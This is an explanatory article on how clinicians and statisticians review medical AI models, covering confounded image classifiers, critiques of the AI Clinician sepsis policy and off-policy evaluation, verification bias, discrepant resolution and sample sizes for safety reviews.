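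The haemoglobin classifier had an AUROC of 0.79 on held-out images. The features it used included eyeliner as well as paler blood vessels on the surface of the eye, a known sign of anaemia. When the generator made the eyeliner thicker and denser, the predicted probability of low haemoglobin rose, and so did the predicted probability that the person was female. Women of reproductive age are more likely to have low haemoglobin and to wear eyeliner. The panel concluded that developers would need to deal with this before anyone used such a model. Eyeliner would have helped the classifier on the held-out images too, so the AUROC did not reveal the problem.

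*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes the four categories into which the panel sorted its findings. The examples come from the two accounts, though placing the bone example in its category is an interpretation.

| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Known association | Streaks in the lens and cataract |
| Known in the literature, but could need further statistical examination | Bones that stand out more on an X-ray and a prediction that the patient is Black |
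| Novel association that needs investigation | Paler eyelid edges and high blood sugar |
| Probably confounded or otherwise biased | Eyeliner and low haemoglobin |

In the bone example, studies have reported differences in average bone density between racial groups. The panel declined to call these differences biological because the dataset had no information on nutrition, environment or other possible causes. A single checkbox for "plausible" would not have recorded that uncertainty.

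The panel's knowledge of where the images came from could matter as much as its medical knowledge. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, and blood sugar tends to rise too, yet a thicker ring made the classifier predict lower blood sugar. The images came from an eye-screening programme for people with diabetes, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The panel suggested that the older people who remained were healthier than usual.

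These categories are informed opinions, and there is little evidence that they are reliable. Most of the panel members had co-written the paper. They discussed the findings together, and the paper does not report whether a second panel would have sorted them in the same way. Two of the eight classifiers had AUROCs of only about 0.70, although the researchers had aimed for roughly 0.8 to ensure there was something worth explaining. The experts could not describe some of the changes, even when they could see them. The method works best on images that follow a standard format, such as X-rays, and works poorly on ordinary photographs of skin.

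An expert panel can also produce a convincing explanation that turns out to be wrong. One X-ray classifier predicted patients' recorded race, and high collarbones made it less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones look higher when staff take the X-ray at the bedside. Black patients in the United States are hospitalized more often, so the panel expected them to have more bedside X-rays, which would have produced the opposite pattern. Lang and Cole-Lewis report that the researchers then checked the dataset and found that Black patients made up a smaller share of bedside X-rays than of standing ones, consistent with what the classifier had learned.

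## Reviewing recommended treatments that few patients received

Researchers could score the skin-lesion classifiers against a recorded diagnosis for each photograph, but there is no recorded correct answer for a model that recommends treatments. Hospital records show how each patient fared on the treatment they received, but not how the same patient would have fared on another. If a model recommends a drug that the doctors did not give and the patient dies, nobody knows whether the drug would have helped. Measuring how often the model agrees with the doctors does not solve this, since a model that always agreed would add nothing. The recommendations furthest from usual practice most need checking, but few past patients received them.

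### How the AI Clinician learned to treat sepsis

The best-known case is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It advises on intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give and when.

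The researchers trained the AI Clinician with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which series of actions earns the most reward. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, but a program can't experiment on patients in this way, so the AI Clinician learned from 17,083 past stays in the Boston intensive-care database.

1. The researchers cut each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 states, each a group of patients with similar readings.
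2. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often each action in each state led to each other state. If doctors took an action 100 times in one state and 30 of those patients were in a particular new state four hours later, the model gives that change a probability of 30%.
4. They assigned a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. An algorithm then found the action in each state with the highest expected reward.

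The resulting rule, which recommends one action for each state, is called a policy. The researchers built 500 versions, chose one, and tested it on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients at those hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

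Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using records of patients treated under a different policy. The AI Clinician's developers used a version called weighted importance sampling, which relies mainly on patients whose doctors happened to give the treatment the policy recommends. It gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. If a quarter of the patients in a given clinical state received the recommended dose, each of them counts four times.

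The weights multiply from step to step, so an estimate can depend on very few patients. If doctors matched the policy half the time at each step, only about one patient in a thousand would match it for ten steps in a row.

By this method the AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9 at the 128 hospitals, on a scale from −100 to 100. But Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of the 500 versions a policy of giving no fluid or vasopressors also scored higher than the doctors.

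For example, a hypothetical hospital might have 1,000 patients with sepsis, 200 of whom are severely ill in a way that the records do not capture.

| Patients | Number | Died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less ill, no vasopressor | 800 | 40 |
| Severely ill, vasopressor | 190 | 76 |
| Severely ill, no vasopressor | 10 | 8 |

Under the doctors' care, 124 patients died, or 12.4%. If 80% of severely ill patients die without vasopressors, a policy of never giving the drug would raise the death rate to 20%. The method instead estimates a death rate of 5.9%, about half the doctors' rate, because it looks at the 810 patients who did not get the drug, of whom 48 died. If the records included severity, the method would count each of the ten untreated severely ill patients 20 times and get the right answer, though that answer would depend on ten people.

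Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, so its score is not comparable with those of other policies. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from the same bias, because a policy that exploited it would recommend no treatment, whereas the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This is a fair defence against the specific charge, but in making it they concede that the method can rate a plainly dangerous policy above the doctors. A high score alone therefore cannot show that a policy is safe.

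### Reading a simulated course beside the chart

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) offered clinicians a way to examine such a policy. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 stays, and searched for recommendations likely to reveal a flaw.

To look for surprisingly aggressive advice, they first found the 15 states in which doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. They examined one that occurred 632 times in the training data, in which patients had mostly normal readings apart from a slightly high white-cell count. The most common treatment, given 161 times, was no vasopressor and 30 cc of fluid, about enough to keep the drip line open. The policy recommended 848 cc of fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor, a combination doctors had given 6 times.

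To find surprisingly optimistic predictions, the researchers simulated five courses for each test patient and looked for patients who did much worse than their simulations. Each simulated course starts from the patient's actual state. The program applies the recommended treatment, draws the next state at random using the learned probabilities, and repeats until the course ends in survival or death or reaches 20 steps. The researchers, who included a physician, then read the simulated courses alongside the patient's real readings and clinical notes.

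The patient with the aggressive recommendation was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, she was breathing without a ventilator, and doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors. They were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid after an X-ray had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. The policy would have restarted the fluids and vasopressors, probably making the fluid in her lungs worse. She went home five days after the operation.

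The simulated courses were odd in other ways. In two of the five, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most she left while still on the drug. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and watch them before they leave intensive care. Her simulated blood pressure also hardly changed after the drug, although real vasopressors work within half an hour.

The patient with the optimistic prediction had collapsed with pneumonia and a large mass in his lung, which proved to be advanced cancer. He, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort care, and he died. In all five simulations he was alive after 90 days, and in two of them his stay ended within four hours. The model's inputs did not include the cancer, and fluids and vasopressors could not have cured it.

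### From two patients to the whole dataset

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two patients chosen for being unusual cannot show that a model is generally wrong. They therefore used the cases to form questions, which they then answered with the whole dataset.

They traced the early endings to how the developers had prepared the data. The records stopped after 20 steps, and the developers had added a final jump to "survived" or "died" for patients still in intensive care. A critically ill patient at step 20 therefore looked like someone whose stay had just ended, and the model learned that a stay could end suddenly at any point.

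Komorowski and colleagues had checked the model's realism in their reply by simulating 2.5 million courses. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in reality, and the average length was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. Ji and colleagues compared the full distribution of lengths and found far too many short simulated courses, a problem that could not be seen from the averages.

The model's aggressive recommendation was based partly on a small sample. In the surgical patient's state, all six patients who received the recommended treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the common treatment. The model ranked the recommended treatment higher because 100% is more than 92%. But if the two treatments were equally good, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived, so the result is almost no evidence for the aggressive treatment.

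The AI Clinician's developers had tried to prevent this by excluding any action that doctors had taken fewer than five times in a state. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. However, an action taken only six times still passes the five-time limit. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, doctors had taken it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 for the most common action. Those states account for 26.2% of the steps in the training data. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of them, and the policy recommended one in 87.

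The discharges on vasopressors had a similar explanation. The model records only the highest dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who received the drug briefly and then recovered appears to be discharged while still taking it. This was uncommon in the real data, but the policy chose treatments aimed at producing it.

| Stays that ended in survival | Ended on a vasopressor | Ended on a large dose |
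| --- | --- | --- |
| Real stays with a recorded discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Real stays cut off at 20 steps | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated stays under the policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The physician contributed by noticing that the simulated discharge made no medical sense. A programmer could have computed the percentages in this table at any time, but would have needed a reason to do so.

### Showing experts the records that matter most

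Trajectory inspection examines the policy and its simulated patients. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, instead had an expert examine the data behind a policy's score. A transition is one step in a patient's record: the state, the treatment, and the state that followed. They measured each transition's influence by removing it and calculating the score again:

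influence = |score without the transition − original score| / |original score|

The researchers sent any transition with an influence above 5% to a clinician, who judged whether it was typical of how patients respond. If it was not, the researchers could correct or remove it, limit their conclusions to other patients, or declare the score unreliable. No clinician is needed when an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the recommended treatment, because the data then cannot support a score.

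The researchers tried this on intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy was to give each patient the most common treatment among the 50 most similar cases, and the reward depended on the next blood pressure reading. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions used for the evaluation.

One flagged transition, with an influence of 29%, showed a sudden fall in blood pressure that staff had not treated. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and normal pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was probably a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another, the patient became less conscious as blood pressure fell, but the record showed treatment only in the next step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp. When the researchers replaced the low reading with the last normal one and moved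 the late treatments one step earlier, neither transition was influential any more.

The method uses an expert's time efficiently, because a doctor can review six transitions but not 6,863. But the doctor's explanations were judgements, and the study had no independent record to confirm them. The method also misses errors spread over many patients. In the invented hospital, removing any one of the 810 untreated patients changes the estimated death rate by at most 2% of its value, so the method would flag nobody, even though the estimate is less than a third of the true rate.

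### How doctors respond to the advice

These reviews look for flaws in a policy. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) instead studied whether clinicians find a policy's advice acceptable. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, they showed 24 intensive-care clinicians advice from a rebuilt AI Clinician. Each clinician thought aloud while treating four patients on screen, one without the AI and three with it. The researchers chose moments when the advice differed from what doctors most often did.

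| Response | Clinicians | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took parts of the advice, such as the fluid but not the vasopressor |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted all of it when unsure, otherwise none |
| Trust | 2 | Followed at least part of it every time |

Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and in 33% when they did not, so the advice changed few decisions. Explanations led clinicians to rate the AI as more useful but not to follow it more often.

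Many objections concerned departures from usual practice. Guidelines recommend giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, and eight clinicians expected the AI to do the same. When it recommended a vasopressor for a patient without low blood pressure, one said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Eleven clinicians wanted bedside information that the model lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or whether blood pressure rose when they lifted the patient's legs.

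The researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, because nobody knew the best treatment for these patients. The results therefore show what clinicians would accept. A clinician who rejected the advice may have avoided a mistake or missed a better treatment.

### Error or improvement?

Jeter and colleagues objected that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received vasopressors and so did not need the AI developed by Komorowski and colleagues. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this objection treats doctors' choices as the gold standard, when a useful model might find that more patients should get a low dose. They cited a randomised trial in which early use of a vasopressor brought shock under control more often. But they also accepted that their first model might have learned some wrong decisions, and said it was nowhere near ready for use on patients.

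Both sides can be right, because a policy's general tendency can be sound even when its advice for particular patients is bad. Some evidence can help distinguish the sound tendency from the bad advice.

| Evidence | Suggests an error | Leaves room for an improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past patients who received the treatment | A handful | Many, at several hospitals |
| The model's predicted course | Contradicts known effects of the drug | Fits them |
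| The patient's chart | Contains a good reason for the doctors' choice that the model lacked | Contains no such reason |
| Trials of the treatment in similar patients | Harm or no benefit | Benefit |

The advice for the surgical patient fails the first three checks, so a reviewer can reject it with some confidence. The general preference for earlier vasopressors does better because it has some support from trials. Passing those three checks does not show that a treatment is better.

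A blinded panel can provide another kind of evidence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sepsis model, which finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' stays and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. With twelve possible treatments, that leaves about eight moments per treatment on average. In off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions overall, but not in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

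Five experienced intensive-care physicians then rated every treatment option for six complex cases without seeing the model's advice. Another 228 physicians chose treatments for the same cases. Without the AI, they chose an option with the panel's top rating 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, but the gain could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen a top-rated option 31.8% of the time.

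Clinicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in only 26.8% of decisions. When the advice was poor, they often chose a neighbouring option, for example keeping the fluid and changing the vasopressor. An acceptance rate would not have shown this. But the panel's ratings measure agreement with expert opinion, so they would have been low for a real improvement that experts did not yet believe in.

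Researchers also compare patients whose care matched a policy with patients whose care did not. In the AI Clinician study, death rates were lowest when doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones. The study averaged doses over a stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. Patients whose care matched the policy may also differ from the others in other ways. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a similar comparison for policies trained with rewards drawn from clinical notes. It describes the results as associations that show clinical alignment, not that a policy is optimal.

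The same difficulty affects a larger study of vasopressin, which doctors often add when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, is not enough. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to data from 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals. According to Lesnick's summary for JournalFeed, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting earlier, at a median of 4 hours after shock began instead of 5. Patients whose care matched the model's recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other factors.

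Nearly a third of patients received vasopressin, so this advice rests on far more data than the AI Clinician's advice for the surgical patient. But The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this model's rule for when to start, so the rule could still be an improvement. But patients who received the drug early could have had more attentive doctors, or differed in ways that the records do not capture. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, told CHEST Physician that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

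*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends running a policy silently on current patients, then showing its advice to clinicians on a limited scale, before a controlled study of patient outcomes. During the silent run, before the patient's outcome was known, researchers could ask doctors why they were holding back vasopressin. If the doctors mostly cited facts missing from the model's inputs, such as a scan or the patient's wishes, the model's advice would probably be wrong for those patients. Answers that mostly cited habit would strengthen the case for testing earlier vasopressin in a trial.

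## Choosing which cases reviewers see

Ji and colleagues deliberately picked the patients most likely to expose a flaw in the AI Clinician, which is a good way to find faults but not to measure how common they are. Developers often create a similarly unrepresentative set by accident when they send clinicians only the model's alerts, or only the cases where the model and the label disagree, and even expert reviewers then can't judge the cases left out.

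### Reviewing only the alerts

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Clinicians review the 170 alerts and judge every chart correctly. They find that 80 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of 47%. They learn nothing about the 20 patients the model missed. If it had missed 200, its sensitivity would have been 29% instead of 80%, and the review would have given the same result.

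Verification bias arises when a model's output influences which patients get checked, and researchers then treat the checked patients as if they represented all patients. It makes sensitivity look too high and specificity look too low. It used to be common in studies of diagnostic tests. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

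Checking every patient doesn't solve the problem if the checks differ, as when specialists read the flagged charts but researchers use billing codes to determine whether unflagged patients were ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

### Adding a sample of unflagged patients

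The hospital may not be able to review all 830 unflagged charts, but it could review a random sample of 166, or one in five. On average, the sample will include 4 of the 20 missed patients. Multiplying 4 by 5 gives an estimate of 20 missed patients and a sensitivity of 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.

Without that weighting, the estimates are badly wrong even though reviewers judged every chart correctly. If the developer pools the 336 reviewed charts, the model appears to have caught 80 of 84 ill patients (95%) and cleared 162 of 252 healthy ones (64%).

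Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, worked out this design for algorithms that search electronic health records. They applied it to an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence in 3,336 patients, with limits of 125 to 175 on the number of unflagged charts for reviewing each outcome.

The weakness is that the estimate depends on a handful of missed patients. In the example, reviewers could easily find 2 or 6 instead of 4 by chance, which would put the sensitivity at 89% or 73%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical screening study of 500 people. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those turn out to have cancer. The uncorrected sensitivity is 91% and the corrected one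 is 57%. The corrected figure would be 77% with two cancers among those 40 people and 87% with one, so a single patient changes it by ten points. Cronin and Vickers also found a published study of a cervical cancer test with a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which would have been 70% if the researchers had found one missed case.

Tang and colleagues' formulas can predict the margin of error before chart review begins. These are approximate results for the 1,000 patients in the example.

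| Unflagged charts reviewed | 95% margin for sensitivity |
| --- | --- |
| 83 | ±21 points |
| 166 | ±14 points |
| 415 | ±7 points |

Stratified sampling can reduce the margin of error without adding charts to the review. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed patients are among the 166 whose scores fell closest to the alert threshold. The hospital could review 83 of those 166 and 83 of the other 664, counting each missed patient it finds twice in the first group and eight times in the second. The margin would fall from about 14 points to 11. The low-scoring group still has to be sampled, because otherwise the estimate would leave out any missed patients in it.

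The gain from choosing which cases to review depends on knowing where errors are likely to be. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, risk-based sampling helped when missed cases clustered in certain risk groups and did little when the risk score predicted them poorly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which plans human reviews alongside a language model's ratings, reports needing up to 12.9% fewer human reviews in a favourable case.

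### Reviewing only the disagreements

In discrepant resolution, experts re-examine only the cases where the model and the label disagree. Researchers then correct the labels and score the model again. This misses errors in cases where the model and the label agree, though it seems an efficient use of experts' time because every disagreement must involve an error.

Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, the labels are wrong in 50, the model is wrong in 100, and both are wrong in the same way in 30.

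| Model | Label | Cases | Do experts see them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 880 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 70 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 30 | No |

The model matches the label in 910 of 1,000 cases, so its measured accuracy is 91%. Experts review the 90 disagreements and find that the model was right and the label wrong in 20 of them, which raises its measured accuracy to 93%. Its true accuracy is 90%, so the review has made the measurement less accurate even though the experts made no mistakes.

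The review cannot lower the score, because it can turn a disagreement into a match but not the reverse. Flipping a coin to settle the 90 disagreements would decide about 45 in the model's favor and give it a score of about 95.5%, which is higher than its score after expert review.

If reviewers resolve every disagreement correctly, the resulting score equals the true accuracy plus the share of cases in which the model and the label made the same mistake. The practice is partly defensible because, if the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 5 cases. The score would then rise from 86% to 90.5%, much closer to the true 90%. But a model trained on labels from the same source can learn the mistakes in those labels, and reviewing the disagreements doesn't show how many it has learned.

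The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, rejects the practice of retesting only the patients on whom two tests disagree. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls this "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of imperfect labels. In the guidance's example, a new test agrees with an older, imperfect test on 211 of 220 patients (95.9%). Retesting the other nine with a reference standard raises this to 219 (99.5%). If all 220 had been checked against the reference standard, the new test would have been right on 212 (96.4%). The error in sensitivity is larger, since the new test appears to have caught 45 of 46 ill patients but really caught 44 of 51. Both tests had missed six of the ill patients, so those six were never retested.

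The FDA advises researchers to publish the original table of agreements and disagreements and not to calculate accuracy from a revised one. Experts who see only the disagreements can tell whether the model or the label is right more often, but not by how much. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, they must also check at least some of the agreements against a reference standard. The guidance is not binding and concerns tests with yes-or-no results, but the arithmetic applies to any model scored against labels.

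Researchers still report revised figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes retesting 62 discrepant results, after which agreement on positive results "improved" to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of another infection test, takes a better approach. It reports that a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but it doesn't change any results.

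In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist re-read the 78 of 1,664 answers that an automated grader had marked wrong, along with 38 pairs of answers in which the model had answered one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. This is a sensible way to find out how serious the known errors are. The review could lower the error count if some of the 78 answers proved correct, but it could hardly raise it, because nobody re-read most of the answers marked right.

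The remedy takes little extra review. If the experts in the example also review a random 91 of the 910 agreements, they will find about 3 shared errors. Each represents ten, so the estimated total is 30, and subtracting 3 points from the 93% gives the true 90%. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* traces this idea to a 1998 proposal by Meier. It also works for panels that discuss only their disputed cases, like the retina specialists in the Google study. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits AI systems' clinical decisions, three annotators score each decision and a senior reviewer settles the cases that are referred. The senior reviewer also receives a random 10% of the cases that were not referred, which shows how often the referral rule misses an error.

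### Two studies that chose differently

In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026) had experts review only cases in which a language model disagreed with hospital staff. They used language models to extract eight facts from 2,416 reports of procedures that remove clots from the brain's arteries. Staff without formal clinical training had already recorded the same facts, and the best model matched them 94.8% of the time. For each fact, the researchers drew 20 of these disagreements at random. Two stroke physicians and four medical students voted on the right answer, and the votes of more experienced reviewers counted more.

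| Fact | Model right | Staff right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clot-dissolving drug given | 100% | 0% |
| Stroke severity score | 95% | 5% |
| Blood flow after the procedure | 90% | 5% |
| Stent in the neck artery | 80% | 20% |
| Balloon widening of the neck artery | 70% | 30% |
| Stent inside the skull | 50% | 50% |
| Balloon widening inside the skull | 5% | 95% |

The 0% in the first row covers only the reports where the staff and the model disagreed about the drug, so it does not mean the staff were always wrong. The staff agreed with the model on about 95.5% of the reports, and nobody checked whether both were wrong in some of those.

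The study supports the conclusion that the model was right more often than the staff on most of the facts. Zhong and colleagues count seven of the eight, although one was the tie on stents inside the skull. They also describe the best models as having "near-expert accuracy", but to support that claim, the experts would have needed to read some reports on which the model and staff agreed. They did not use the votes to raise the 94.8%, and they acknowledge that the conflicts may not represent all the reports.

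Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, had physicians review both cases on which two models agreed and cases on which they disagreed. The researchers tagged 18,707 health questions from public test sets by features such as topic, purpose and level of risk, using a rule-based program for the 3,271 about data from wearable devices and GPT-5.2 for the rest. No correct tags existed, so they had a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, tag about 5,000 of the questions. Two physicians, who did not know which model had produced which tag, then reviewed 40 questions on which the models agreed about topic, purpose and risk, and 40 on which they differed about at least one of the three.

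The physicians rated 97% of GPT-5.2's tags as reasonable, but the published counts show that this figure leaves out the disputed tags, for which the physicians chose between two options instead. The researchers' combined estimate, which does include them, is 89.6% to 91.7%. For risk, for example, the models agreed on 85.9% of questions. If 96.9% of the agreed tags are reasonable and half of the disputed ones are, the total is

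0.859 × 0.969 + 0.141 × 0.5 = 0.90

The researchers assumed that half the disputed tags were right, which they consider conservative. The physicians judged whether a tag was reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet than correctness. But because they saw both kinds of question, the estimate can include errors that the two models shared.

### When reviewers find nothing wrong

A developer would be mistaken to conclude that a model is safe because clinicians read 50 of its outputs and found no harmful ones. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed the same mistake among surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. They recommended what is now known as the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about 3/*n*.

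If a share *p* of outputs is harmful, the chance that *n* random outputs include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. With 300 outputs and no harmful ones, the limit is about 1%. With 50 it is about 6%, so a model that gave harmful outputs for one patient in 20 could still pass. If a model produces 10,000 outputs a month at a hospital, a 1% rate would mean 100 harmful ones.

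A small sample is weak evidence even when reviewers confirm every case. *One note in three* (2026) studied software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. An independent clinician checked 12 of the errors the study had found and confirmed all 12, but the 95% interval for the share of reported errors that were real extended down to 75.8%.

The rule also assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful output. If they notice only half, the limit for 300 clean outputs doubles to 2%. *One note in three* cites a software vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra errors may have been false alarms. If they were all real, the clinicians noticed about a quarter of the faulty notes, and the limit after a clean review of 300 notes would be about 4%.

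### Enriched samples and subgroups

Random samples contain few examples of anything rare, so researchers often add extra rare cases. In the screening example, a developer might select 50 of the 100 ill patients and 50 of the 900 healthy ones. The model flags about 40 of the ill and 5 of the healthy, so the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are still correct. But 40 of the 45 alerts are right, an apparent positive predictive value of 89%, compared with 47% in practice. The developer can correct this by counting each ill patient twice and each healthy one 18 times, which restores the 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones. The corrected figure is imprecise, because one more false alarm among the 50 healthy patients would lower it from 47% to 43%.

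Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, describe a system that checked a language model's statements about heart disease against published guidelines. A physician reviewed 100 of the statements it had accepted. These were all 11 that a second model had disputed in a sample of 300 accepted statements, plus 89 drawn at random from the other 289.

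| Group | Share of the 300 | Reviewed | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undisputed | 96.3% | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |
| Disputed | 3.7% | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |

The physician found 5 errors in 100 statements, but the disputed group was heavily over-represented in the sample. Weighting each group by its true share gives an error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. The system had accepted 14,274 statements in all, so about 450 of them could be wrong, with a range from about 100 to almost 1,000.

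A large review can still include very few cases from the patients of most concern. In the test sets that Rajkomar and colleagues studied, adults over 65 accounted for 4.6% of the questions and children for 6.4%, and 73 of the 18,707 questions involved suicidal thoughts. If clinicians reviewed a model's answers to a random 300, they would see roughly 14 questions about older adults, 19 about children and one about suicidal thoughts. If they found no harmful answers, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers would be 1% overall but about 19% for older adults.

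The FDA recommends testing across the whole range of disease severity and reporting results for each hospital and relevant patient group. It also warns against studies that include only very healthy and very ill people, because the cases in between are usually harder to diagnose.

### Working back from the claim

A developer can avoid most of these problems by deciding what the review should establish before choosing the cases.

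| Claim | Cases to review | Number needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can make this kind of error | Cases that look suspicious | One confirmed error |
| About half of the alerts are right | Random alerts | About 100 for a margin of ±10 points, 400 for ±5 |
| The model catches about 80% of ill patients | All alerts and random unflagged patients | 166 unflagged charts for ±14 points in the example |
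| Fewer than 1% of outputs are harmful | Random outputs | 300 if none is harmful, about 475 if one is |
| Fewer than 1% of outputs about children are harmful | Random outputs about children | The same numbers again, all about children |

A developer who plans for exactly 300 outputs, with none allowed to be harmful, can fail even with a good model. If the true rate of harmful outputs is 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, there is a 45% chance that the 300 will include at least one. With 630 outputs and up to two harmful ones allowed, the same model would pass about 87% of the time, and a pass would still give a 95% upper limit of 1%. The developer has to fix both numbers in advance, because adding cases after a bad result until the total looks acceptable would let through more unsafe models than the 95% limit implies.

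## How seeing the model's output changes a reviewer's judgement

If reviewers find no harmful outputs among 300, this supports an upper limit of 1% on the rate of harmful outputs only if they notice every harmful output they read. How often they notice one depends partly on what they have already seen. Reading a chart before learning that the sepsis alert fired is a different task from reading it with the alert shown at the top.

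### Answering first or checking an answer

In independent reading, clinicians answer the question themselves, and researchers then compare those answers with the model's. In verification, clinicians see the model's output and approve, correct or reject it.

Independent reading measures agreement between the reviewer and the model. It takes longer than verification, and it can count harmless differences against the model, such as recommending a different but equally good antibiotic. In verification, a reviewer can approve an answer that she would not have written. But verification measures what reviewers will accept, and it exposes an error only if someone notices it.

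Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and reviewers approve every correct output but notice only 40% of the errors. They reject 8 outputs and approve 92. A much worse model, right in 60 cases, gets 84 approvals. In general, if *a* is the model's accuracy and *d* is the share of errors that reviewers notice,

approval rate = 1 − *d*(1 − *a*)

The difference between two models' approval rates is therefore their true difference multiplied by *d*. Here 20 points shrink to 8.

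### How many errors reviewers catch

A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 found one of the lowest detection rates. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that junior clinicians in simulated encounters caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, or made-up statements, in medical information from GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians caught none, and detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher. At a detection rate of 15.8%, the two models in the example would get approval rates of 97% and 94%.

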